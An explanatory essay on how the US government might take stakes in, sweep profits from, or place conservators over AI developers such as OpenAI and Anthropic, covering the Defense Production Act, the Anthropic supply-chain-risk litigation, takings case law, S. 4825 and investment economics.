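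The idea predated that summer's disputes over model releases. Altman had first raised it with the administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). That makes it less likely that OpenAI invented it to get a particular model released, though the company might still have hoped for better treatment.

Trump has encouraged the idea without committing to it. He said in June that he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution" and that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. In a TIME interview published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing the leading developers but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also notes that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company.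 No agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic was known by early December.

The reports do not specify whether the shares would carry votes. Even with votes, a 5 percent stake would give the government little power to demand dividends. If the government distributed 5 percent of the stake's value each year, OpenAI's contribution would provide $2.1 billion, about $6 per American. The government would share in any loss of value but not have to cover the company's debts.

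Axios warns that a stake would give the government a financial interest in deciding whether to restrict an OpenAI model. The stake's value is small compared with the federal budget, so it might not matter much to an official worried about a serious danger. It could matter more to a president who liked to point to the government's investment gains, as Trump does with Intel. A fund that held equal stakes in all the leading developers would at least give the government less reason to favor one of them.

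### Promises that companies make themselves

A company can also promise away some of its future profits before it has any. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it created a profit-seeking arm controlled by its nonprofit. The arm's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. If one of the first investors put in $1 million and their share of the profits came to $500 million, they would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $400 million.

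The cap worked like a profit sweep with a very large reserve. It took nothing from a moderately successful company but nearly all the profit of an extraordinarily successful one, and investors still bore the losses.

OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025, long before it could take effect, and converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent and a warrant for more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful. If OpenAI's value far exceeds the old limits, the foundation could have far less money for its public purpose than it would have had under the cap.

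Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, a developer would sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits above a set fraction of the world's total economic output. In one illustrative schedule from the proposal, the developer would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything higher.

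If world output is $120 trillion, a developer with a yearly profit of $100 billion would owe nothing under the clause. At $200 billion, it would owe $0.8 billion. At $3 trillion, it would owe about $371 billion, or an eighth of its profit. The clause would not draw on the company's reserves during the years when it most needed them, and it would not change who ran the company.

The Windfall Clause relies on early commitment, since a company may accept a large obligation while the profits still seem improbable but would find it much harder to accept once they were close. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a company will try to escape such a promise as the profits become more plausible. Investors had pressed OpenAI for the change, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment depend on it. A Windfall Clause would be more durable if an outside party could enforce it and the company could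 not amend it alone. No leading developer is known to have signed one.

### Control and surplus compared

In the table, control increases from top to bottom and the claim on surplus increases from left to right. The last row shows conservatorship for comparison.

| Control over the company | No claim | Only very large profits | A limited share | Half of what the company distributes | Everything above a reserve |
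|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none specified | – | Windfall Clause (proposed); OpenAI's profit cap (adopted 2019, ended 2025) | Nvidia and AMD revenue share (agreed, due even without a surplus); 5 percent of OpenAI (reported talks) | – | – |
| Votes that usually follow the board | – | – | Intel stake (agreed) | – | – |
| Veto over named decisions | US Steel golden share (agreed) | – | – | – | – |
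| Half the votes, plus board seats | – | – | – | S. 4825 (proposed) | – |
| Full control | Conservatorship without a separate financial agreement | – | – | – | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under the 2012 sweep |

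## Legal authority and compensation in the United States

The US government would need legal authority to take over an AI developer, and it might also have to pay compensation. If officials lack authority, a judge can order them to give the company back. If they have it, the takeover goes ahead, but the Fifth Amendment may require "just compensation" for any private property taken for public use. The compensation for a lawful takeover can be extremely large or almost nothing, as it was for the shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

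### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, with steelworkers about to strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on behalf of the United States and under his orders. The government bought no shares. Sawyer acted in most respects as a conservator, though he did not have that title.

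Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize companies during labor disputes and had decided against it. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

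Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI developer without a statute would probably argue that Congress had been silent. The developer could reply that Congress has given presidents a detailed set of powers over industry and left this one out.

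A company's consent avoids most of these legal problems. Lawfare contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's stakes in Intel and other companies, whose boards formally agreed to the deals. A company that has signed a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court, even if it signed under pressure.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law officials mention most often in connection with AI developers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's main section contains powers of very different strength.

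The government routinely requires companies to fill defense orders before other orders, and this power would give the military priority over other customers for an AI developer's existing service. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely examined it.

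The government's case weakens as an order goes further beyond the company's existing products. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. An order for Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use might count as an order for the same product on new terms, or for a product that Anthropic does not sell. Rozenshtein thinks that question is open and that the breadth of the allocation power may favor the government. An order to retrain the model looks much more like a demand for a new product. It would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a developer's training choices as speech.

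None of these powers would let the government replace a developer's directors, approve its budget or collect its profits. The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Another part of the Act lets the government buy products and pay for new production capacity. Lawfare reports that the Defense Department apparently relied on that part to take a stake in the mining company MP Materials, with the company's agreement. It might also support an investment in a developer's data centers if the developer agreed. As of February 2026, the Act was due to expire that September, so any order issued after that would depend on Congress having renewed it.

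The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two laws that Truman did not use, comes closer to authorizing a seizure. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them, though the government must pay a fair rent. Congress wrote the law for factories, and a court might well doubt that it covers an AI model. Even if it did, the government could run the plant only to produce what the military had ordered, which is much narrower than running the whole company.

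### Emergency economic powers

Declaring a national emergency activates powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, but it does not by itself let a president take over a company. The broadest of these statutes for economic matters is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers threats that come largely from abroad. It lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and the president could probably use it to stop a developer from selling a stake to a hostile government.

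The 1977 law lets the president take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreign parties that had a part in the hostilities or attack. The president could not use this power to take an American developer's own property.

A president might argue that foreign shareholders give a developer's property a foreign interest, and that the power to direct transactions therefore allows him to run the company. This argument would cover most large American companies, since nearly all have foreign shareholders. The Supreme Court recently rejected a similarly broad reading when it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein connects that decision to the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress meant to grant vast powers in vague language.

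### The threat against Anthropic and what followed

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted those limits but now wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

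Anthropic refused, and the administration then did almost the opposite of what Hegseth had threatened. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. It also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that it is hard to call a company a security risk while also claiming that the country cannot defend itself without that company's product.

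The administration relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a California judge blocked the government in late March while the case continued, and that the government appealed. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under one of the laws, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description, and it called the government's evidence for its actions "slim".

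The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on September 25. It had earlier refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military technology during a war.

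The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the court's reasoning. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words in the law all describe hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced contract terms the government disliked. The court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. It found that a chance to object after the decision was enough when officials needed to act quickly.

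On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision was known by early December.

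No court has ruled on whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act, because the government never issued the order. Both cases concern the government's right to choose its suppliers, which is much less controversial than a right to run one of them. They are still relevant to a conservatorship because the two courts disagreed mainly over a few words in two similar laws. The D.C. Circuit's approach suggests that if a future statute let an agency take over a developer that posed "a risk to national security", without requiring bad intent, judges might let officials decide what counts as such a risk.

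### Who could appoint a conservator today

No federal statute appears to let an agency appoint a conservator for an AI developer. FHFA's power covers Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. Banking regulators have similar powers over banks and credit unions, and state insurance regulators have them over insurers. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a statute specifically authorizes the acquisition. That restriction might stop officials from using a developer as an arm of the government after gaining control of it some other way.

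Courts can appoint outside managers, usually because a company is insolvent, someone has committed fraud, or the owners cannot agree. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, lets its Court of Chancery appoint a custodian when shareholders or directors are deadlocked, even if the company is financially healthy. In 2015 the court appointed a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose votes were split evenly between its two founders' factions. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017.

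The government cannot use this route at a company in which it owns no shares. It might become available under S. 4825, Senator Sanders's bill to give a public fund half of each large AI company. If the fund and the private shareholders repeatedly tied in board elections, either side could presumably ask for a custodian. The judge would choose the custodian and set the limits of the custodian's powers, and might not make the choices the government wants.

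### What a new law would need

Congress could write a conservatorship law for AI developers under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The law would need grounds for conservatorship that could apply to a solvent company, such as a serious security breach or a refusal to stop a dangerous training run. It would have to apply to a class of companies, because the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person or company by statute.

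It would also need a fair procedure. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court let a federal agency put a savings and loan association under a conservator before giving it a hearing. The Court called this drastic, but accepted it because savers might withdraw their money during a long investigation. A government could make a similar argument about model weights, which someone could copy during the proceedings. The argument would be weaker if the danger came from a model that the company did not plan to release for six months.

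FHFA funds its work by charging the companies it regulates instead of relying on yearly appropriations from Congress, and a federal appeals court upheld that arrangement in January 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Ninth Circuit affirms FHFA funding mechanism* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient for Congress to have named the source and purpose of the money. The lower court had added that the law limits the charges to the agency's reasonable costs. A conservator of an AI developer could probably charge the developer for the conservator's work in the same way. The ruling would not justify a profit sweep, which takes money regardless of what supervision costs.

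The president would need the power to dismiss the head of the new agency. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect FHFA's single director from removal without cause. S. 4825 would give similar protection to the seven members of the commission managing its fund. The commission's size might help it in court, but a president who wanted to dismiss a member would argue that this protection is also unconstitutional.

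Congress would need to decide who receives the surplus and who covers the losses, because a conservator's powers do not determine either. It could also repeat the clause in the 2008 Act that prevents courts from interfering with the conservator. This would make the takeover easier to carry out but leave claims for money as the owners' main protection.

A conservator might avoid some of the constitutional problems that an outside order would cause. If the government orders unwilling managers to retrain a model, they can argue that it is forcing them to express views they reject. If a conservator holds the board's powers, the order comes from the company's own legal management instead. Courts could easily refuse to let Congress avoid the First Amendment this way, and nobody has tested the argument.

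### Paying for a temporary takeover

The government can owe compensation even if it never becomes the owner and later gives the company back. In May 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered his interior secretary to take over coal mines to prevent a national strike. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for more than five months. The company's managers stayed on as agents of the United States, and the government ordered them to fly the American flag and put up signs marking the mine as US property.

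In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that its control of the company was a formality and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for losses caused by a wage increase during the seizure. Justice Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that a government that runs a business is normally entitled to the profits and must bear the losses. A fifth justice, Stanley Reed, agreed with the award but thought the government should not have to cover every loss a business makes during a seizure.

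In Black's view, a conservator could send an AI developer's profits to the Treasury, but the Treasury would also have to cover the developer's losses. It would probably owe the owners rent as well, since compensation for a temporary taking is usually based on the value of using the property. The D.C. Circuit mentioned reports that valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. If a court set the annual rent at an assumed 5 percent of $900 billion, the government would owe $45 billion a year for a company whose surplus has so far been a few billion dollars at best.

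The government could also owe compensation for customers lost during a conservatorship. During the Second World War, the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years, leaving the company with no plant to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that rent for the building and machines was not enough, because the company had spent years building up its trade and could have sold it along with the business. An AI developer whose customers moved to rivals during a conservatorship would have a similar claim, but it would have to prove that the takeover caused them to leave.

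The government usually owes much less compensation for ordering a company to stop doing something than for taking the company over. Courts decide whether most regulations are takings by weighing the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the kind of action the government took. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. The government might therefore owe nothing if a regulator delayed a model's release, but billions if a conservator took over the company to achieve the same delay.

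### Property taken while the owner keeps an interest

In some years, the US government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop to keep prices up. The share was 47 percent in the 2002–03 season and 30 percent the next year. A government-controlled committee could sell or give away those raisins, and the growers were entitled to any proceeds left after costs. They received less than the raisins had cost to grow in one of those years and nothing in the other. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over any raisins, and the government fined them about $680,000.

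In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine justices found a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. Neither the raisin growers' right to possible leftover proceeds nor their freedom to grow something else changed this. Roberts accepted that a limit on raisin sales might have hurt the growers just as much without being a taking. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented because the growers still had a financial interest in the raisins.

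The decision makes it hard for a government to defend a sweep by arguing that shareholders keep their shares and might eventually receive something. It would apply most clearly to property that a conservator physically took and used, such as a developer's chips. Profits are harder to classify, because a shareholder does not own the company's cash and usually has no right to a dividend until the directors declare one.

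### Is a levy in shares a tax or a taking?

The cost of S. 4825 to the government depends heavily on whether its share transfer counts as a tax or a taking. The government does not pay compensation for a tax. If a court treated the transfer of OpenAI shares as a taking, the government would owe about $426 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, and the bill would amount to only a forced purchase.

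Supporters can cite Congress's broad taxing power and the Supreme Court's statement in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes are not takings. The bill sets a general rule based on a company's receipts from AI and does not single out one owner. In 1911, the Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, and a tax on large AI businesses could look similar. The company gives up no cash or equipment, and existing shareholders keep all their shares. Courts have also rejected nearly every claim that a tax was too high to be constitutional.

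Opponents can answer that the levy takes half of a company, even though it is called a tax. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their combined stake would fall by half. In *Horne*, growers had to deliver a fixed proportion of their crop in kind, and the bill similarly demands a fixed proportion of ownership. The fund would also receive votes and board seats, which raise no money by themselves. A cash tax leaves the owners in control of whatever remains, whereas this levy would transfer part of that control.

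A second objection would apply even if the levy were a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. The standard example of a direct tax is a tax on owning property. Dividing this levy by population would make no sense, because each state's share would be unrelated to where AI companies or their shareholders were. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on shareholders' portions of certain foreign companies' undistributed income, but expressly did not rule on taxes on wealth.

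The bill's supporters have a reasonable case that the government has a general power to tax AI companies, but a much weaker case that it can use this method. The voting rights and the 50 percent target make the levy look like an acquisition. A cash tax that companies could choose to pay in nonvoting shares would be legally safer. But it would not give the government the control that Sanders wants, and companies without spare cash would have little real choice about how to pay.

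### The lawsuits over the net worth sweep

Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in court over the sweep since 2013, and most have lost. The courts divided the dispute into three kinds of claim: that FHFA had exceeded its powers, that the government had taken property, and that FHFA had broken the companies' contract with their shareholders.

In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected most claims of the first kind. It held, over a dissent, that the 2008 Act barred courts from blocking or reversing the sweep, because FHFA had acted within its powers as conservator. But the Act did not protect FHFA from claims for damages. The court noted that Congress had let the conservator cancel burdensome contracts within a reasonable time, which would have been unnecessary if the companies' contracts had stopped binding them when the conservatorship began.

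The Supreme Court reached the same result on FHFA's powers in *Collins v. Yellen*, with no justice dissenting on that point. The Court reasoned that because the Act let FHFA act in its own interests, FHFA could serve the public even when this was not best for the companies. FHFA could reasonably have concluded that the sweep would end the circular draws and so protect the funding the mortgage market relied on. The justices did not have to decide whether the sweep was the best solution. The shareholders won their argument about the president's power to dismiss FHFA's director, but that did not undo the sweep, because the officials who adopted it had held their posts lawfully.

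The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large money claims against the US government, rejected shareholders' takings claims in *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022). It held that the shareholders could not sue on their own behalf, because the sweep had taken money from the companies and any loss to shareholders resulted from that. A claim on the companies' behalf failed too. The court reasoned that the law had already given FHFA control over the companies' assets, so the companies no longer had a property right to exclude the government. Two other shareholders also lost in August 2025, according to Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025).

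The contract claim succeeded. Under Delaware and Virginia law, each party to a contract must use any discretion it has in good faith, even if the contract does not say so. The shareholders argued that they had never agreed to a conservator that would give away every possible dividend. The first jury could not agree in 2022, but a second found for the shareholders in 2023 and awarded them $612.4 million, which became $812 million with interest.

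The D.C. Circuit upheld the award on July 24, 2026, in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (FindLaw). FHFA argued that *Collins* had already found the sweep reasonable. The judges answered that the question in *Collins* was whether FHFA could reasonably think the sweep would serve the public, while the jury had to decide whether shareholders could reasonably have expected it. Witnesses had called the sweep unprecedented. The jury had also heard that FHFA and the Treasury made a "renewed push" for it after receiving a report that the companies had just earned more than their fixed dividend.

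FHFA also claimed that its broad discretion left no room for an unwritten duty. The court held that such a duty matters more when one side has broad discretion. Abboud, in *D.C. Circuit Review*, finds it ironic that FHFA's wide powers helped cause this dispute, since Congress probably granted them to prevent disputes.

The $812 million award was about 0.5% of the extra money the companies had paid the Treasury. By the end of 2022, they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the fixed dividend. The trial judge had ruled out damages for lost dividends, so the shareholders relied on the $1.6 billion fall in the companies' share values on the day of the announcement. One group of shareholders sought up to $48 billion, based on what investors had paid for their shares, but the D.C. Circuit refused.

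Asianet Newsable reports that the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in October 2026. In early December, FHFA could still ask the Supreme Court to take it. The shareholders sued the two companies as well as their conservator, so the companies may end up paying for at least part of a decision they did not make.

The ruling does not stop FHFA from adopting another sweep. The judges observed that anyone who bought new shares today could no longer call a sweep unprecedented, and so would find it much harder to win damages.

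### The AIG rescue

The insurer American International Group (AIG) was about to run out of cash in September 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it a loan of up to $85 billion, on condition that the government received almost 80 percent of the company. AIG's board accepted. Starr International, a large shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, later sued the government for tens of billions of dollars.

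The trial judge in *Starr International Co. v. United States* ruled in 2015 that the law allowed the Federal Reserve to charge AIG interest on its loan but not to demand ownership of the company. The judge still awarded the shareholders nothing, reasoning that they had lost nothing by giving up most of the company, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would probably have been worthless.

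In 2017 the Federal Circuit threw out the finding that the government had acted unlawfully. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue, so Starr could not bring it. The court therefore did not decide whether the government could demand shares in return for a loan.

Together, *Starr* and the Federal Circuit's *Fairholme* decision create a serious problem for the owners of any company under a conservator. If the loss belongs to the company, so does the claim, and the conservator decides whether to bring it. To give owners real protection, a law would have to let shareholders, or the directors the conservator replaced, bring the claim themselves.

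### Which results would apply to an AI developer

Many of the results in the sweep cases depended on a statute that does not cover AI companies, which limits how useful those cases are to a government.

| Result | What it rested on | Would it apply to an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts could not block the sweep (*Perry Capital*, *Collins*) | The 2008 Act's limits on courts and its broad grant of power to FHFA | Only if Congress passed similar provisions |
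| The sweep was not a taking of the companies' property (*Fairholme*, 2022) | FHFA's legal control over companies that Congress had created and regulated | Doubtful, especially for assets that existed before a new law |
| Shareholders could win damages for breach of contract (*Fairholme*, 2026) | State contract law, and the fact that nobody had expected a sweep | Probably, unless the law announced the sweep in advance |
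| Shareholders could not sue over the company's loss (*Starr*; *Fairholme*, 2022) | General rules about who owns a claim | Probably |
| The president can dismiss a single agency head (*Collins*) | The Constitution | Yes |

AI developers differ from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac especially in their regulated status. Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a 1992 law had already allowed a regulator to put them into conservatorship, so anyone who bought their shares after that could have known about the risk. Investors in Anthropic or OpenAI bought shares in ordinary Delaware corporations that no agency had the power to take over. They could argue much more convincingly that a conservatorship had upset their reasonable expectations.

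Compensation would also depend on whether the developer was solvent. AIG's shareholders received nothing at trial because they would have been worse off without the government's rescue. A healthy developer's owners would measure their losses against what the company would have been worth had it kept growing, and those losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

A government could reduce the compensation it might owe by passing a conservatorship law well before using it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a chemical company's secret safety data as property. It held that the government might owe compensation for using data the company submitted under a legal promise of secrecy, but not for using data submitted once the law openly allowed it. Model weights are probably trade secrets as well, so a developer that trained a model after Congress passed a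 conservatorship law would have a weaker claim than one that trained it before.

Advance notice would not entirely remove the government's duty to pay. Monsanto had handed over its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, and the Court in *Horne* refused to treat the freedom to sell raisins as a similar government benefit. The justices would have to decide whether selling access to an AI model is closer to a benefit the government grants, like permission to sell a dangerous pesticide, or to an ordinary freedom, like selling raisins.

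## Effects on investment

A court can order compensation for an AI developer's existing owners, but it cannot make anyone invest new money. The usual argument against a profit sweep is that it deters this new investment. Companies pay for many of their projects with retained profits, which a sweep takes. Outside investors could replace that money, but only if they expect a return. A full sweep leaves nothing to pay them with, so investment stops.

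### How well the argument fits AI developers

Losing retained profits would reduce investment much more at an oil company than at an AI developer. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion from investors by mid-2026, while its surplus was a few billion dollars at best. Losing that surplus would barely affect its research budget today. The loss would matter more in a few years if developers began to pay for data centers out of their own earnings.

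A sweep's effect on investors is especially important because developers rely so heavily on outside money. The Congressional Research Service cites projections that AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and one estimate of $7.5 trillion in additional spending from 2026 through 2030. People who buy a developer's shares now mostly expect to profit many years from now. If they believed a sweep would still be in force then, they would have little reason to buy. A sweep they expected to end in two years would discourage investment much less.

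Unlike shareholders, lenders are paid before a sweep, because interest is a cost that the company covers before it has any surplus. Borrowed money also adds as much to liabilities as to assets, so a sweep based on net worth cannot take it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed throughout their sweep, but the Treasury backed them. A lender to an AI developer with a small reserve and no such backing would bear most of the loss if a new model failed, so it would probably charge a high rate or ask for chips and data centers as security. A swept developer could therefore still raise money for equipment that a lender can repossess, but would struggle to raise any for research.

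### How much of the profit a state can take

Suppose a project costs 10 and returns 15 after a year. Investors who require a 20 percent return must get back at least 12. If the state takes a share *s* of the profit of 5, investors receive 15 − 5*s*, which is at least 12 only if *s* is no more than 60 percent.

| State's share of the profit | State receives | Investors get back | Investors' return |
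|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 50 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.5 | 13.5 | 35 percent |
| 60 percent | 3 | 12 | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 | 11 | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 5 | 10 | 0 |

At 80 percent the project would still produce 5 more than it cost, but nobody would fund it, so the state would collect nothing.

The limit is lower for risky projects. Suppose the project returns 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, still averaging 15. The state takes its share of the profit of 20 when the project succeeds and pays nothing when it fails. Investors now receive 15 − 10*s* on average, and the project is worth funding only while *s* is below 30 percent. A large company can reduce this effect by deducting its failures from the profits of its successes. An AI developer that puts most of its money into one or two new models is less able to do so.

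### A state that also pays

If the state instead pays the same share of the cost as it takes of the return, investors earn the same rate of return as they would without the state. With a share of 80 percent, the state puts in 8 and investors put in 2. The state gets back 12 and investors get back 3, a return of 50 percent. Investors' rate of return is also unchanged at any other share below 100 percent, and for both the risky project and the safe one.

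If the company could deduct the full cost of each investment from its taxable income at once, the tax it saved would be the state's contribution to the investment. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, describe the tax authority under such a tax as a "fair, dormant partner" in the company. They credit the economist E. Cary Brown with the first analysis of it, in 1948.

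A developer without profits owes no tax for deductions to reduce, so the state would have to pay it cash instead. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A state with a half share would have owed the company roughly $5.5 billion for that quarter, plus more for any data centers it was building. Few governments would want to pay that much, and according to Howitt and Sinn, none had adopted the tax as of 1989.

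The state's share of the return must also stay the same as its share of the cost. If a project costs 10 and returns 15, and the state pays 20 percent of the cost, investors put in 8. They need 9.6 back, which they get only if the state takes no more than 36 percent of the return. If they expect it to take half, they expect to receive 7.5 and lose money, so they will not invest.

A third condition is that the rate must not rise with the size of the gain, which rules out an ordinary profit sweep. *The right tax at the right time* explains that the partnership otherwise fails, because the state takes a larger share of the successes than it pays of the failures. A sweep's rate rises about as steeply as possible, since it takes nothing below the reserve and everything above it.

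### Research budgets under a sweep

A profitable developer that has already filled its reserve could spend too much on research. Suppose the reserve is 30 and the developer expects to end the year with a net worth of 40, so it will owe the state 10. If it spends 10 on research before the year ends, its net worth is 30 and it owes nothing. The state has in effect paid for the research and will take whatever the research earns, so shareholders neither gain nor lose.

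Buying chips does not have this effect, because a developer that spends the 10 on chips still has a net worth of 40 and owes the state 10 in cash that it has just spent. A sweep based on net worth thus favors salaries and rented computing over equipment that the company owns. The starvation argument is therefore right about data centers and probably wrong about research, at least while the company has a surplus to spend.

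Managers care about research even when shareholders do not, because they may want better models, larger teams or a stronger reputation. If a project costs 10 and returns 8, the managers lose no money of their own, and the shareholders who would normally object have no money at stake. The state does, so its officials have good reason to start checking the budget, which a conservator would already have the power to do. Even a state that had wanted only the profits would then have to judge whether a training run was worth several billion dollars, relying mostly on advice from the people who wanted to do it.

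Mexico tried to avoid this problem at its state oil company, Pemex, by limiting the costs that Pemex could deduct. *Natural Resource Taxation in Mexico* (Shah 2021), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, describes the rules before 2019. On land and in shallow water, Pemex could generally deduct costs only up to 12.5 percent of the value of its oil, though a minimum allowance per barrel raised this limit when prices were low. The state then took 65 percent of the rest. Together with a royalty, this gave the state at least 60.1 percent of revenue whether or not a field made a profit, compared with an average of about 18 percent across 63 countries.

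Shah applied the rules to a typical offshore project and found that its annual return would fall from 35 percent before tax to 6.8 percent after, too little to justify the investment. Pemex could sometimes do better by deducting a new field's costs from the income of older ones. But the limit meant to prevent waste also ruled out good projects.

Leaving investors with a meaningful share of both costs and gains would be better. If the state's share were 80 percent, investors would lose 20 percent of any money managers wasted, which would give them a reason to complain. But they would also need a way to make managers listen, and shareholders have no vote under a conservator.

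### Raising money under S. 4825

Once the public fund owned half of a developer, Senator Sanders's bill would require the developer to issue the fund one share for every new share it issued to others. If a developer with 200 shares after the initial transfer sold 10 more to an investor, it would also have to issue 10 to the fund. The investor would then own 10 of 220 shares, or 4.5 percent, instead of 10 of 210, or 4.8 percent.

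The investor can make up for that difference by paying less per share, but existing private shareholders cannot, and they lose much more than one would expect from the percentages. Suppose the company is worth 1,000, with private shareholders and the fund owning 500 each, and the company raises 50 from a new investor. It is now worth 1,050. The fund must own half, or 525, and the new investor owns 50, which leaves 475 for the existing private shareholders. They have lost 25, and the fund has gained 25 without paying anything.

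To get back to 500, the existing private shareholders need the company to turn the 50 into something worth 100. Very few investments are worth twice their cost as soon as a company makes them. The project in the earlier example costs 10 and returns 15 after a year. It is worth 12.5 today to investors who require 20 percent, which makes it a very good project. But if the developer paid for it by selling shares, it would have to be worth 20 today, or return 24 after a year, for the existing private shareholders to break even.

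The initial half stake does not cause this problem. If the developer pays for the project with retained earnings or a loan, the fund and the private shareholders share the cost and the gain equally, much as in Brown's partnership. Howitt and Sinn reach a similar result for a constant tax on dividends, which discourages companies from selling new shares but not from investing their profits or borrowing. That would be a mild drawback for most established companies, but AI developers depend far more on selling new shares, so the bill would add the largest cost to their main source of funding.

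Congress could remove the cost by exempting shares that a developer sells for cash. In the example, the sale of 10 shares would then reduce the fund's stake from 50 percent to 47.6 percent. The fund would slowly lose control as the company grew, which is presumably why the bill has no such exemption.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill would also prohibit a covered AI company from being "held by any entity" engaged in any other business, and would give existing companies 90 days to comply. That would rule out as owners the cloud-computing companies that now hold shares in AI developers and, read literally, might rule out many investment funds. The same provision would forbid an AI company to lend to other businesses, but it does not expressly forbid them to lend to the AI company.

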